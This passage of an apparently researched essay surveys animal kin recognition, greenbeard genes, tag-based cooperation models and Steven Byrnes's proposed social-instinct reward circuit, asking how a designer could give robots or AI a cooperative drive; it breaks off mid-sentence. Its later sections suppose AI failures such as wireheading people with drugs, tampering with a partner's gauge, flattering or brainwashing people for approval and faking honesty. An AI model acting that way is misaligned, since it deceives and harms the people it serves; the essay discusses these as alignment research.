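A newly hatched gosling needs to follow its mother, but its genes can't contain a picture of her in particular. Filial imprinting gets round this by learning. As *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes it, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object that it sees during a critical period 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and from then on follows that object around. In nature this is almost always the mother. Goslings separated from her will imprint on other animals, and even on boots and boxes. (The essay goes on to propose a brain circuit for this, as a model for human social instincts.)

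The inherited part of the rule is therefore only a rough filter for suitable objects and a period of about three hours. This usually works because the conspicuous thing beside a hatching egg is nearly always a goose. The learned part can be quite specific. Common murres, another colonial seabird, call to their chicks while the chicks are still breaking out of the egg. In a 1968 experiment described in *Cognitive Processes in Avian Vocal Development*, hatched chicks given a choice of two loudspeakers approached the one playing the call they had heard in the egg.

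An owner could copy this scheme by having A learn what a fellow robot looks like during its first day in the depot. The owner would no longer have to define "similar", but A could learn to treat anything left in the depot that day as a fellow robot, and would keep doing so if its rule never updated.

### Mistakes without a deceiver

Cues like these cause mistakes even when nobody exploits them. Sharp, McGowan and colleagues (2005) showed in *Learned kin recognition cues in a social bird* that long-tailed tits learn their calls as nestlings from the adults that feed them, and later respond differently to recordings of relatives and non-relatives. Morinay, Woodward and colleagues (2025) review thirty years of work on the species in *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin-directed cooperation in a social bird*. Of 181 helpers, 57% helped a pair that included a parent, offspring or sibling,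 and another 13% helped a pair with a more distant relative. The remaining 30% helped non-relatives, although researchers have found no benefit to the helpers from doing so.

Helpers that fed the chicks of unrelated birds most likely mistook those birds for relatives, because the birds' calls were as similar to the helper's as a relative's would have been. But helpers probably use some other cue as well, since they bring more food to broods that are more closely related to them, and their effort doesn't vary with the similarity of the calls.

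Mammals make similar mistakes. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos*, a six-year study of wild kangaroos, found an adoption rate of 3%. The adoptive mothers weren't close relatives of the young, adoption didn't improve the young's survival, and it was more common where kangaroos were crowded. Poor recognition explains this pattern better than kindness to kin. By comparison, red squirrels adopt at a rate of 0.2%, and researchers attribute those adoptions to kin selection.

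### Forged cues

Animals can exploit any cue that triggers help if they can produce it easily. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and observers have recorded it in the nests of 276 species. The cuckoo chick throws out the hosts' eggs or chicks and gets all the food. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* reports that the begging of a single week-old cuckoo can be as loud as that of a whole brood of the hosts' chicks. As well as sending false signals, cuckoo chicks respond to the hosts' signals, going quiet when the foster parents give an alarm call.

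Many hosts throw out odd-looking eggs, yet *Nestling odour modulates behavioural response in male, but not in female* names only a few species, such as the superb fairy-wren, that reject a parasitic chick of another species. Accepting such a chick seems absurd when it is several times the size of its foster parent. One explanation is that accepting whatever hatches is safer than learning which chicks to accept. Suppose a bird learned what its chicks look like from its first brood. If a cuckoo had emptied that nest, the bird would learn the cuckoo's appearance and might reject its own chicks in every later year.

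Starlings lay eggs in one another's nests, and they can identify some of these foreign eggs by timing alone, without a template. *Are Female Starlings Able to Recognize the Scent of Their Offspring?* reports that both parents reject an egg that appears before the female has started to lay, but rarely reject one afterwards. An egg that appears before then can't be hers, whatever it looks like, so the rule never leads the parents to reject her own egg. However, it can't detect foreign eggs that arrive after she starts laying.

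Chemical cues can also be faked. Ants identify nestmates largely by a blend of waxy substances on the body, and the caterpillar of the Alcon blue butterfly carries a blend similar to that of certain ants' larvae. Workers normally feed whatever smells like their larvae, so when they find one of these caterpillars on the ground, they take it home and feed it, often at the expense of their own brood.

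An imitation can even draw a stronger response than the real thing. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. An oystercatcher tried to sit on a giant dummy egg instead of its own. Biologists call these supernormal stimuli. They show that the inherited rule need not contain a description of an egg or a parent. A preference for larger eggs does no harm if nests never contain unrealistically large ones, so natural selection did not set an upper limit. The similarity bonus for robot A could fail in the same way. If it grows with the strength of a classifier's output, the object that produces the largest bonus may look less like a robot to the owner than B does.

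### Greenbeards

Hamilton also considered a drive that doesn't depend on kinship. A single gene could give its carriers a visible mark, enable them to detect the mark in others and make them help whoever has it. The helper and the recipient might be otherwise unrelated, but the help would still go to copies of the gene. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example of such a mark, which gave the idea its name.

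This is very close to the rule the owner wrote for the robots, with the radio prefix as the beard. Its well-known weakness is that a mutant can keep the beard but never help. If each meeting gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper, a greenbeard that both gives and receives help nets b − c, while the mutant gets the full b. Such "falsebeards" leave more offspring and take over, after which the beard no longer predicts who will help. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains that the mark and the helping must therefore come from the same gene or from genes so closely linked that they rarely separate, which is why biologists expected greenbeards to be rare.

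Some cheats carry the mark of a cooperator but avoid the sacrifice, and recent experiments have created them on purpose. When the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium* runs out of food, its cells gather into a single structure. About 80% become spores, and the other 20% die to form a stalk that helps the spores disperse. One protein on the cell surface acts as a mark, and another acts as its receptor. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, deleted the receptor gene and left the mark in place. In an equal mixture with normal cells, the altered cells mostly stayed out of the stalk, and the normal cells produced 24% fewer spores than expected. The cheating worked only on partners with the matching version of the mark.

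But a pure population of the cheats made fewer than 200,000 spores, compared with 1.4 million in the mixture. The cheats depend on the helpers they exploit, which should limit how far they can spread.

Yeast has a different protection against cheats. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, studied a gene that makes cells clump together when their surroundings turn acid. The sticky cells grow more slowly in normal conditions, but more of them survive the acid. Cells without the gene, the cheats, can enter the clumps and benefit, which reduces the number of sticky cells, but most stay outside. After 36 hours in a mixture that began half and half, sticky cells made up over 80% of the clumps and under 20% of the loose cells. When Wu and Han started with one cheat per hundred sticky cells, the cheats stayed at around 1% in normal conditions and declined in acid.

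A sticky cell's mark is its stickiness, which also protects its neighbours, so a cell that stops contributing largely loses the mark too. But a robot can send the radio prefix whether or not it gives way. The owner could link the two by having the charger issue a signed message only to robots that have unplugged for others, but then A would be rewarding a record of good behaviour, not similarity.

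### Cooperation by tags

Could an arbitrary mark still support cooperation if it weren't tied to helping? Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, argued that it could. Each of the 100 agents in their simulation has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance T. When agent A meets agent B, it donates if

|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ T of A.

A donation lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. An agent with tag 0.42 and tolerance 0.02 would donate to one with tag 0.43 but not to one with tag 0.50. Each agent gets three chances per generation to donate to a randomly chosen partner, and higher scorers leave more offspring. The offspring inherit tag and tolerance, with occasional mutations. The agents have no memory and rarely meet the same partner twice.

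Over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents donated in 73.6% of meetings. Cooperation rose and fell repeatedly. A cluster of agents with nearly the same tag would grow to 75% or 80% of the population, and their tolerances would slowly drift upwards. Then a mutant with a similar tag and a very low tolerance would appear, collect donations from the cluster and give almost nothing back. Its descendants replaced the old cluster and, because they shared a tag, donated to one another. The donation rate dropped to 4.3% when agents had two chances to donate instead of three, and to 2.2% when the donor lost 0.6 per donation.

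Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, noticed that two agents with identical tags always donate to each other, however intolerant they are, because an agent donates when the difference between tags is ≤ its tolerance, and tolerance can't fall below zero. Since offspring usually copy their parent's tag exactly, most of the population had identical tags and had to donate to each other. When Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance fall just below zero, so that an agent could refuse everyone, the donation rate dropped to 1.48%. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model independently and found that other small changes had much the same effect.

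| Version of the model, three chances to donate | Donation rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.6% |
| Agents may refuse identical tags (Roberts and Sherratt) | 1.48% |
| "<" in place of "≤" (Edmonds and Hales) | 0.0% |
| Slight noise when offspring copy tags (Edmonds and Hales) | 1.5% to 5.1%, depending on how the model settles ties |

In a reply printed with the objection, Riolo and colleagues accepted that identical agents had to donate but denied that this built cooperation into the model. They pointed out that Roberts and Sherratt's version produced mutants that never donate, and did so at a very high rate. With fewer such mutants, cooperation could return, since new cooperative groups could form as cheats destroyed the old ones. That is a fair point about the size of the collapse, but it doesn't explain the last row of the table, where cooperation nearly disappears when agents merely inherit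 slightly imprecise tags. Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, later reported that tags alone may not sustain widespread cooperation without an existing bias towards similar others.

This objection is close to fatal for evolution, because nothing stops a mutant from refusing to give. The owner of a robot fleet is better placed, because they can install compulsory giving in every robot and keep it there. But they can't install it in a rival's robot that sends the same prefix.

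### When a crude cue is good enough

An inaccurate cue can still be worth using. On the Sheffield figures, helping is worthwhile for a long-tailed tit if its average relatedness to the brood is above roughly 0.0287/0.292, or about 0.1. Relatedness is 0.20 when helpers choose relatives and zero when they choose strangers, so about half of all helpers could choose strangers before helping stopped being worthwhile. The actual share is about 30%, though more accurate recognition would still help the birds.

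An animal's surroundings can help it direct care to its kin. Many long-tailed tits, especially males, settle near relatives, but they still have to choose, because two adults picked at random in the valley have only about a 7% chance of being close relatives. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* says that misdirected care can arise when the circumstances are rare, when helping is only a small burden, or when animals discriminate imperfectly, and notes that these conditions can occur together. A crude rule also works only if deception is difficult or uncommon. The male frogs' territory rule would be easy to exploit, except that another pair would first have to court and lay eggs in a place that the male defends. Where faking the cue is easy and beneficial, as it is for cuckoos, a parent that follows a crude rule can lose its entire brood.

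The radio prefix lacks most of these protections. Robots from many firms share the street, and a rival can copy the prefix with a line of code. The owner's rule also lacks the feedback that kept the animals' rules roughly accurate. A bird that feeds a cuckoo leaves fewer offspring, so selection acts against the mistake even though the bird never detects it. But when robot A gives way to an impostor, its reward function adds b to its score, so training makes the mistake more likely.

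## Could a human-like social instinct be written as a reward rule?

People can feel sorry for a friend who is ill in another city. They can't see or hear the friend at that moment, so the feeling can't come from a simple cue like the ones frogs and starlings use. It depends on things they have learned, such as who the friend is and what illness is like, yet the capacity for it seems to be inborn. If someone could work out how genes produce this capacity, the robots' owner could perhaps copy the method.

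Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, has probably made the most detailed attempt. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he looks for an explanation that someone could write as readable pseudocode and that fits everyday experience, evolution and neuroscience.

### Concepts without labels

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and learns everything during the person's life. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genes specify. These circuits include inborn drives, such as hunger and aversion to pain, which work roughly like a reward function.

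Such a rule is hard to write because everything a person knows sits in the part of the brain that learns, as a huge mass of unlabelled entries. Byrnes's made-up example of an entry is that pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184. Suppose an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. Some pattern of activity in your cortex represents the insult, and an inborn circuit has to react to it. Your genes can't have wired the circuit to that pattern, because you learned about Rita, politics and veiled insults after you were born. Saying that the brain learns the connection doesn't help unless you can also identify the signal that shows the learning algorithm when the connection is right.

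Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and the robots' owner faces it too. The pattern in A's network that tracks a waiting robot won't exist until A learns it, as with Hibbard's variable r′.

The problem is this severe only if the cortex starts out blank. Byrnes accepts that a reader could take the problem as a reason to reject that assumption, and he thinks most evolutionary psychologists believe that genes build in some social concepts directly. This dispute matters less for a designer, since many artificial networks do start out random.

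### A crude detector as teacher

Byrnes practises on an easier case, the goslings that imprint on their mother or on a boot. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he proposes a circuit that works as follows:

1. A simple image processor in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything that looks roughly like a mother.
2. During the critical period, this detector trains a predictor, which receives the much richer activity of the gosling's learned visual system. Whenever the detector fires, the predictor adjusts its connections so that whatever the gosling is seeing gets a high score.
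3. When the period ends, the circuit sets the predictor's error signal to zero for good, so the predictor stops changing.
4. From then on, an inborn circuit rewards the gosling for looking at whatever scores highly, for being near it and for planning to get near it.

The genes specify the connection that carries the predictor's output, but they don't need to encode which pattern in the gosling's brain means "mother". Experience determines what triggers that output. The detector uses sensor data, while the predictor's output is an internal signal that the reward function can read.

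If A learned to recognise fellow robots on its first day in the depot, the radio prefix could serve as the crude detector, since only fleet robots would send it there. The detector would train a predictor that takes input from A's camera network. From the next day, a rival would gain nothing by copying the prefix, but would still benefit from copying the paintwork.

A commenter on the essay pointed out a weakness in the third step. The predictor reads patterns in a network that keeps learning, so if the patterns change their meaning, a frozen predictor will gradually stop recognizing its target. Byrnes considered letting the predictor retrain on its own confident answers, for example whenever it is more than 95% sure that it is looking at the mother. He thought this might keep it accurate, or might eventually make it respond to patterns in noise. He has since noted, in the comments on *Neuroscience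 of human social instincts*, that adults can recall memories from decades earlier, which suggests that concepts in a grown brain stay fairly stable. This is less reassuring for a robot whose network might be updated every month.

### Four ingredients

The human circuit begins with inborn detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, touch and gait. These detectors are crude. Byrnes has described the brainstem's face detector as mostly checking for three dark blobs in an inverted triangle. They can give false alarms and also miss real people, just as an inborn spider detector may fire at a centipede and miss a venomous spider that is sitting still. All the person detectors feed a single signal, which Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific". He is confident that something like these detectors exists, because nearly all animals have ways of mating, fighting and caring for others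 that they use only with their own species.

The second ingredient is a set of predictors like the gosling's, but they keep learning. They take the brain's learned concepts as input and learn to predict the detectors' output, so the signal also switches on when a person merely thinks about someone. This is how Byrnes would handle robot B when it is waiting round the corner with its radio off.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why the predictor's position matters. If a brain penalised only the sight of a spider, you could shut your eyes and feel better, and after enough unseen spiders had brought no penalty, you would stop minding them. With a predictor between your concepts and your reward function, the belief that a spider is near brings a penalty by itself, so the aversion lasts. A drive built this way could reward A for believing that it has left the charger free for a robot it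 can't see.

But a predictor can learn the wrong association. If you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, your brain might come to associate her with danger. Byrnes's third ingredient prevents this by controlling attention and the speed of learning. The brainstem forces your attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream, and the predictor learns only while you are attending to what is in front of you. A critic objected that people who see a spider on an exercise bike don't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes answered that they do, very slightly, and that seeing bikes without spiders later removes the effect.

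The last ingredient gives the brain a brief reading of what another person seems to feel. Byrnes sets out the steps in answer to a comment:

1. From sensations in your own body, you form a concept of pleasure.
2. You notice that you smile when you are pleased, so your concepts of smiling and of pleasure become linked.
3. While you attend to your own body, a predictor learns that the concept of pleasure goes with real pleasure.
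4. When you notice someone else, your attention to your own body lapses for a fraction of a second. If that person smiles, the link activates your concept of pleasure, and the predictor's output rises although you may feel no pleasure yourself. Learning is off at that moment, so the predictor doesn't treat this as a mistake to correct.

Byrnes gives the example of Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One predictor takes the sight of Zoe as input and learns to predict that talking to her will be stressful for you. Another takes concepts of feelings as input, and its output rises when Zoe seems stressed. The inborn circuits therefore receive two separate numbers, so they can respond differently to Zoe's feelings and yours.

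If Byrnes is right, social instincts can react directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. You can imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but your hypothalamus can't use that information, because it has signals for pain, arousal and body temperature but none for saxophones.

The commenter doubted that thinking "she's happy" is enough like being happy for this to work, and suggested that people have inborn reactions to facial expressions instead. Byrnes replied that the two thoughts only have to overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. He added that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This is evidence against a theory based only on faces, but the commenter had also mentioned tone of voice, which blind people can hear.

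### The compassion and spite rule

Byrnes draws the resulting circuit as a series of diagrams. In code, it comes to something like this:

```
seen   = person_detector(camera, microphone)  # sensor data
person = seen or person_predictor(concepts)   # internal signal

if person:
    ignore_own_body()
    stop_learning(feeling_predictor)
    feeling = feeling_predictor(concepts)     # internal signal
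    reward += friend * importance * feeling   # internal signals
```

Here `concepts` stands for the activity of the learned network. The value of `feeling` runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight, and `friend` from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. `importance` runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a brief jump in bodily arousal, which in Byrnes's view tracks how much is at stake in dealing with that person. Suppose a friend (`friend` = 0.5) seems fairly unhappy (`feeling` = −0.5), and `importance` is 0.8. The reward is then 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2, so it hurts to think about the friend. If the same person were an enemy (`friend` = −0.5), the reward would be +0.2, which corresponds to spite.

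Only the first line reads sensor data directly, and none reads the actual state of the world, so you get a positive reward if your friend is miserable but you believe all is well. The rule also contains no measure of similarity. A person counts because a detector, or a predictor trained by one, has fired.

The same few lines produce a second drive. The circuit responds most strongly when someone looks you in the eye, turns to face you or calls out to you, and at those moments the person is nearly always thinking about you. The feeling that you pick up is therefore usually a feeling about you, and you learn to seek other people's good opinion as well as their happiness. Byrnes gives names to the four cases:

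| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes once thought that we want approval from people in proportion to how much we admire them. He now thinks how much we want it depends on how much seems to be at stake, so he made importance a multiplier. His nine-year-old son craves his parents' praise but hardly cared about praise from a four-year-old who idolised him.

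Byrnes considers the grounding problem, the detectors and the predictors "rock-solid", and he feels "pretty good" about attention control and the reading of feelings. He describes the compassion and spite rule as much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. He doesn't say exactly how the brain calculates who is a friend, and he concedes in the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025) that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet identified the neurons that would carry the value. The preprint's third version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still offers only a sketch of an answer.

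Byrnes's theory is also hard to test. A commenter on *Social drives 1* worried that Byrnes was adding parts to the model as he went along, and proposed several experiments. In one, researchers would measure tiny movements in people's cheeks and brows while prompts drew attention first to a rival's good qualities and then to the bad ones. On Byrnes's account, people can't see someone as a friend and an enemy at the same instant, so the signs of admiration and hostility should alternate. Byrnes doubted that such experiments were worth doing, because he could easily explain either result. But an experiment can't support a theory that fits either result. This lack of support also weakens the case for copying the rule into a machine, since part of the rule's appeal is that something like it already works in people.

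### Does sympathy need special machinery?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that basic empathy needs hardly any of this, because it arises by default in any brain or program that learns to predict its own rewards.

An agent can't experience every possible situation, so it trains a reward model to estimate reward from its network's internal description of a situation. An efficient network describes "I am eating" and "someone like me is eating" in similar ways. Describing them entirely separately would take at least twice the storage and, Millidge says, twice the data. If the two descriptions are similar, a reward model that generalises smoothly will also give a high value to the other agent's meal. The agent then cares a little about someone else, even though its reward function is purely selfish.

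In a comment on the essay, Byrnes objected that the agent would soon correct this mistake. If you expect a reward when you see someone else eat chocolate, your reward model corrects itself when no chocolate arrives. His *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) develops the point by comparing tofu with feta. They look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork, but no adult keeps liking feta just because they like tofu. After one bite, your brain gives them separate values. By the same reasoning, it should easily give separate values to your own meal and your friend Ahmed's.

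Suppose robot A has learned to expect a reward of 10 from charging and, because of the overlap, predicts a reward of 8 when it sees B charging. No reward arrives. If each sighting lowers the prediction by a tenth, it falls to 2.8 after ten sightings and to 0.3 after thirty. The network can easily separate the two cases because it must represent whose battery is charging. To keep the prediction at 8, the program has to switch off learning whenever A is looking at B, as `stop_learning` does in the pseudocode.

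Millidge conceded that people often lose empathy with age and repeated exposure, and that strong optimisation would probably eliminate the effect. He also suggested that the brain might pass the signal to a region that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and sets the reward accordingly, which is very close to the circuit Byrnes later described. Both accept that the overlap exists. They mostly disagree about whether it can sustain a drive without further machinery, and Byrnes has the stronger argument on that point.

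Another commenter suggested that kindness might be a learned habit rather than a drive. Being nice to others is useful in almost every environment, so ordinary learning might preserve the behaviour for life. Byrnes replied that people drop childhood habits as soon as their situation changes. He grew up knowing that it was illegal for him to drive, but he started driving without a second thought once he was old enough.

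The two also disagree about similarity. Millidge expects empathy to be stronger the more alike two agents are, because their internal descriptions should be closer. He cites findings that people empathise more with members of their own group, and more with species that are more closely related to us. This would give the owner a drive that favours similar agents without anyone having to define "similar".

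Byrnes thinks people care about elephants because something about their cute faces and the way they move happens to trigger our detectors, not because of similarity as such. Evolutionary distance can't easily separate these explanations, because close relatives also tend to have faces more like ours. But rats are more closely related to us than elephants are, and elephants probably get more sympathy. This suggests that the features that trigger a detector can outweigh kinship, though one case doesn't refute a general trend.

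### Putting the instinct into a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines that programmers have built an AI that learns as the human brain does and pursues its rewards with complete indifference to people, and that they ask him what reward function to give it. He would start from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two hostile cases, for example by fixing `friend` at a positive value.

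Detecting people seems to be the easy part. Engineers already have face and speech detectors far better than the brainstem's, and can choose what those detectors respond to. Byrnes has said it would be simple to build a machine that finds cockroaches adorable and kittens disgusting. He would tune the detectors to people and not to animals, because he thinks people mostly want animals treated well and the AI would act on that.

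The AI also needs concepts of human feelings that its reward function can read. One option is to copy the brain, so that the AI has human-like emotions and uses them to understand people's emotions. Another is to show it many videos of people, on the assumption that it will form concepts of emotions to predict what they do. The programmers would then search its network for those concepts and label them by hand. Byrnes leans towards labelling. He suspects it makes little sense for programmers to write the concepts themselves, a third option, because most of the work is in linking each emotion to all the sights, sounds and situations that go with it.

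The AI can learn from videos to respond to other people's feelings, but the people in a video don't react to the AI. Approval Reward would require the AI to interact with live humans who respond to what it does. The programmers could use a video classifier to choose whose approval counts, whereas Byrnes notes that parents can't choose whose approval counts for their teenagers.

The fleet's owner could adapt this by replacing the face detector with a robot detector, but copying the brain's way of reading feelings would be harder. Robot A can recognize in B only the states that A has itself. A has a battery gauge, so it could learn what a low battery looks like from outside. If B also needed to cool its motor and A didn't, A would have no signal of its own from which to learn to recognize that need. A commenter on Millidge's essay raised a similar worry about AI and humans, who share neither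 a body nor an evolutionary history. So although the rule contains no similarity score, this version works best between agents with similar needs. If A's network has learned the concept "B is overheating", the owner could get round this limit by finding and labelling that concept.

Leaving out the hostile cases may also make an AI less likely to learn to punish rule-breakers. A commenter on *Social drives 2* asked how Approval Reward could lead people to punish rule-breakers, since nobody wins approval by punishing until others already see punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes suggested that it begins with ordinary conflicts. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth talks their parents into sushi, Alice starts to see Beth as an enemy and gets angry. Onlookers learn that anger shows what a person cares about, and people can then win approval by getting angry at those who break a popular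 rule. An AI whose `friend` value never drops below zero would lack the first step, seeing someone as an enemy. Byrnes thinks it could still oppose bullies, out of sympathy for the victims and by working out what would help them. That seems plausible for bullying but less plausible for robots that hog a charger, because each victim loses only a few minutes.

### What Byrnes expects to go wrong

Byrnes is pessimistic about his own proposal, and one of his worries is that the AI will care about the wrong things. It may care too narrowly and treat people as most people treat bacteria, or care too broadly and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes considers Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of LaMDA, a Google chatbot, a real example of caring too broadly. Another commenter added that an AI's concern might fade with distance instead of stopping at a fixed boundary, so it could care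 about everyone but very little about foreigners.

Sympathy also gives an agent a reason to narrow the set of others it sympathizes with. It hurts to see a friend suffer, and you can stop the pain by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or coming to see the friend as unimportant, as an enemy or as less than a person. Each of these changes one of the values in the pseudocode. Byrnes says the puzzle is why people don't always escape the pain without helping. He thinks part of the answer is Approval Reward, since people like to see themselves as compassionate. A robot with sympathy alone might learn to turn its camera away whenever B arrived with a flat battery.

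If sympathy does work, a sufficiently powerful AI that wants people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Similarly, robot A might rewire B's battery gauge so that it always read full. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent such behavior, because in people it leads to pride, respect for other people's wishes and a regard for norms.

Byrnes presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that the desire for bliss will eventually win, perhaps by gradually shifting society's norms until they allow it. The optimist replies that a far-sighted AI would notice the drift and object to it. The optimist also argues that since extremely strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and extremely weak sympathy does nothing, some strength in between must do something useful without overriding everything else. The pessimist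 partly accepts this, but it shows only that the effect grows with the strength of sympathy, not that people would be happy with the result at any strength in between. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know which strength to choose.

Approval Reward gives an AI a reason to flatter people if it wants their approval now, and a reason to brainwash them if it wants their approval in the long run. Among humans, the risk of getting caught helps keep approval-seekers honest, but a far more capable AI might not face that risk. The optimist points out that people also try to live up to the standards of figures they have no plan to brainwash, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Byrnes concludes that pride in meeting such standards could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

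Byrnes sees two ways a person can come to take pride in something. Someone may become a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires love wine, or because he loves wine himself and so comes to admire others who do. Byrnes trusts the first route less as a way to make an AI honest, because seeming honest wins as much approval as being honest and is probably easier to learn. He would rather give the AI an inborn dislike of confusion, hoping it grows into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is his favourite because the others he can think of seem worse.

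The last problem affects every version of the rule that uses learned predictors. The designers can either keep correcting the predictors with new labels or stop. If they continue, the AI will eventually reach situations, perhaps created by new technology, where the source of the labels no longer tracks what the designers meant. If they stop, the AI's understanding will keep changing until what the predictors learned no longer means what it did. The frozen gosling predictor had this second problem, as did de Blanc's agent when it discovered a fifth location in its corridor.

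Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but points out that human societies face the same dilemma. If he has to choose, he would mostly keep updating, as people do. For the fleet's owner, that would mean continuing to train A's predictor after its day in the depot, using labels from the street, where any robot can send the prefix.

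## Which cooperative drives have been built, and what information did they use?

Byrnes's circuit is still a proposal, but researchers have built simpler cooperative drives and tested them, mostly in simulation. A simulator stores the whole state of its world, including how hungry the other agent is, and a reward function inside the simulator can use any of it. A robot on a street doesn't have that access, so for each drive that the owner of robots A and B might copy, we need to know whether the reward came from the agent's own sensors, from signals inside its network, or from facts that only the simulator supplied.

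### A partner known only by touch

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, tried to specify a social drive using almost no sensor data. Their two agents are on a circle and can move left, right or stay still. Each feels a buzz when it crosses the other agent, a "shadow" that moves at a fixed distance from the other agent, or a stationary object of its own. The buzz is the same in all three cases, but both agents feel it only when they cross each other. Pairs of people doing this task spend most of their time interacting with each other.

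In earlier simulations, researchers rewarded agents for being near each other, which requires something outside the agents to report where they are. Fernando and colleagues wanted a reward that each agent could compute from its own record of positions, buzzes and actions. They first tried curiosity. Each agent had a predictor that guessed whether the next step would bring a buzz, with confidence p, and the reward was

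1 − p if the guess was right, and pⁿ if it was wrong.

If n is 2 and p is 0.9, the reward is 0.1 for a right guess and 0.81 for a wrong one, so an agent gets the most reward when its confident predictions fail. The agents developed no lasting preference for each other, even though another agent might seem the best source of such surprises. Every predictor fails in some situations, and an agent can find those without a partner.

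Three other rewards did make the agents seek each other out:

- **Imitation.** An agent earns a reward if it causes a pattern of buzzes by moving and then feels the same pattern while standing still, or if it feels a pattern first and then reproduces it. The reward compares only the moments when a buzz starts or stops, because two agents rewarded simply for behaving alike could score perfectly by doing nothing.
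- **Influence.** The two patterns no longer have to match. The reward is the recent rise in mutual information between the buzzes an agent causes and those it feels next, plus the same quantity in the other direction, so an agent gains by influencing and by being influenced.
- **Anticipation.** The reward is the same as for influence, but each agent can act only two steps after it senses something. To respond in time it has to predict its partner, as you do when you finish someone's sentence.

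A stationary object produces none of these rewards because it never responds. The empty shell that sends B's greeting would produce none for the same reason, but a device that echoed A's movements might produce some.

Fernando and colleagues then tested whether the influence reward could support cooperation. One agent saw a signal showing which half of the circle its partner should be in. It gained a point for each step the partner spent there and lost one for each step elsewhere. The partner couldn't see the signal and earned nothing for its position. With the influence reward, the first agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half through their interactions. Without it, the partner didn't cooperate. The influence reward let each agent reward the other by responding to it.

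The three social rewards used only the agent's own sensors and actions, and curiosity also used an internal signal, the predictor's confidence. However, the researchers chose in advance which patterns counted, and assumed that each agent could already tell the buzzes it caused from those its partner caused. They also trained the agents in fixed pairs and don't expect the learned behaviour to work with new partners. The rewards also fall short of what the robots' owner needs, because none of them depends on whether B gets a charge. They give A a reason to interact with B, and any help would have to result from those interactions.

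### Seeing a need and sharing it

A reward can instead refer directly to the other agent's needs. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, based their first test on experiments with capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. One simulated agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. It drops from high to low with a 10% chance at each step, and stays low until the agent eats. The reward is

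r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁),

where D is a deficit, the distance between the agent's energy and its proper level, and β sets the scale. In the coupled version, the deficit is

D = D_own + 0.5 · D_partner.

If β is 1 and low energy counts as a deficit of 1, an agent earns a reward of 1 for feeding itself when hungry. It earns 0.5 for feeding a hungry partner with the coupling, and nothing without it.

Yoshida and Man varied this coupling separately from the agent's ability to see its partner's energy:

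| | Deficit counts only the agent's own energy | Deficit also counts the partner's energy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent can't see partner's energy** | Rarely shares | Shares often, whether or not the partner is hungry |
| **Agent can see partner's energy** | Rarely shares | Shares mainly when the partner is hungry |

Seeing the partner's need wasn't enough to make an agent with food feed its partner, even though the simulation ended for both if the partner stayed hungry for ten steps. This may be because the reward depends on changes in the agent's deficit, so each gain from eating only cancels an earlier loss from getting hungry, and living longer adds almost nothing to the total. The same pattern appeared when the agents had to carry food along a line or across a field, where an agent that ran low on energy couldn't move until its partner fed it.

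The reward function used the partner's true energy level, which the simulator supplied. In the top right cell, the agent's own policy did not have this information. Yoshida and Man say that future agents might infer a partner's state from its behaviour. Robot A could estimate B's charge from how slowly B moves. B could instead send its gauge reading by radio, but then B's owner would control a number in A's reward function.

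Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated prediction from concern in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents use active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. In this game, that mostly amounts to maximising

(1 − λ) · own expected payoff + λ · partner's expected payoff,

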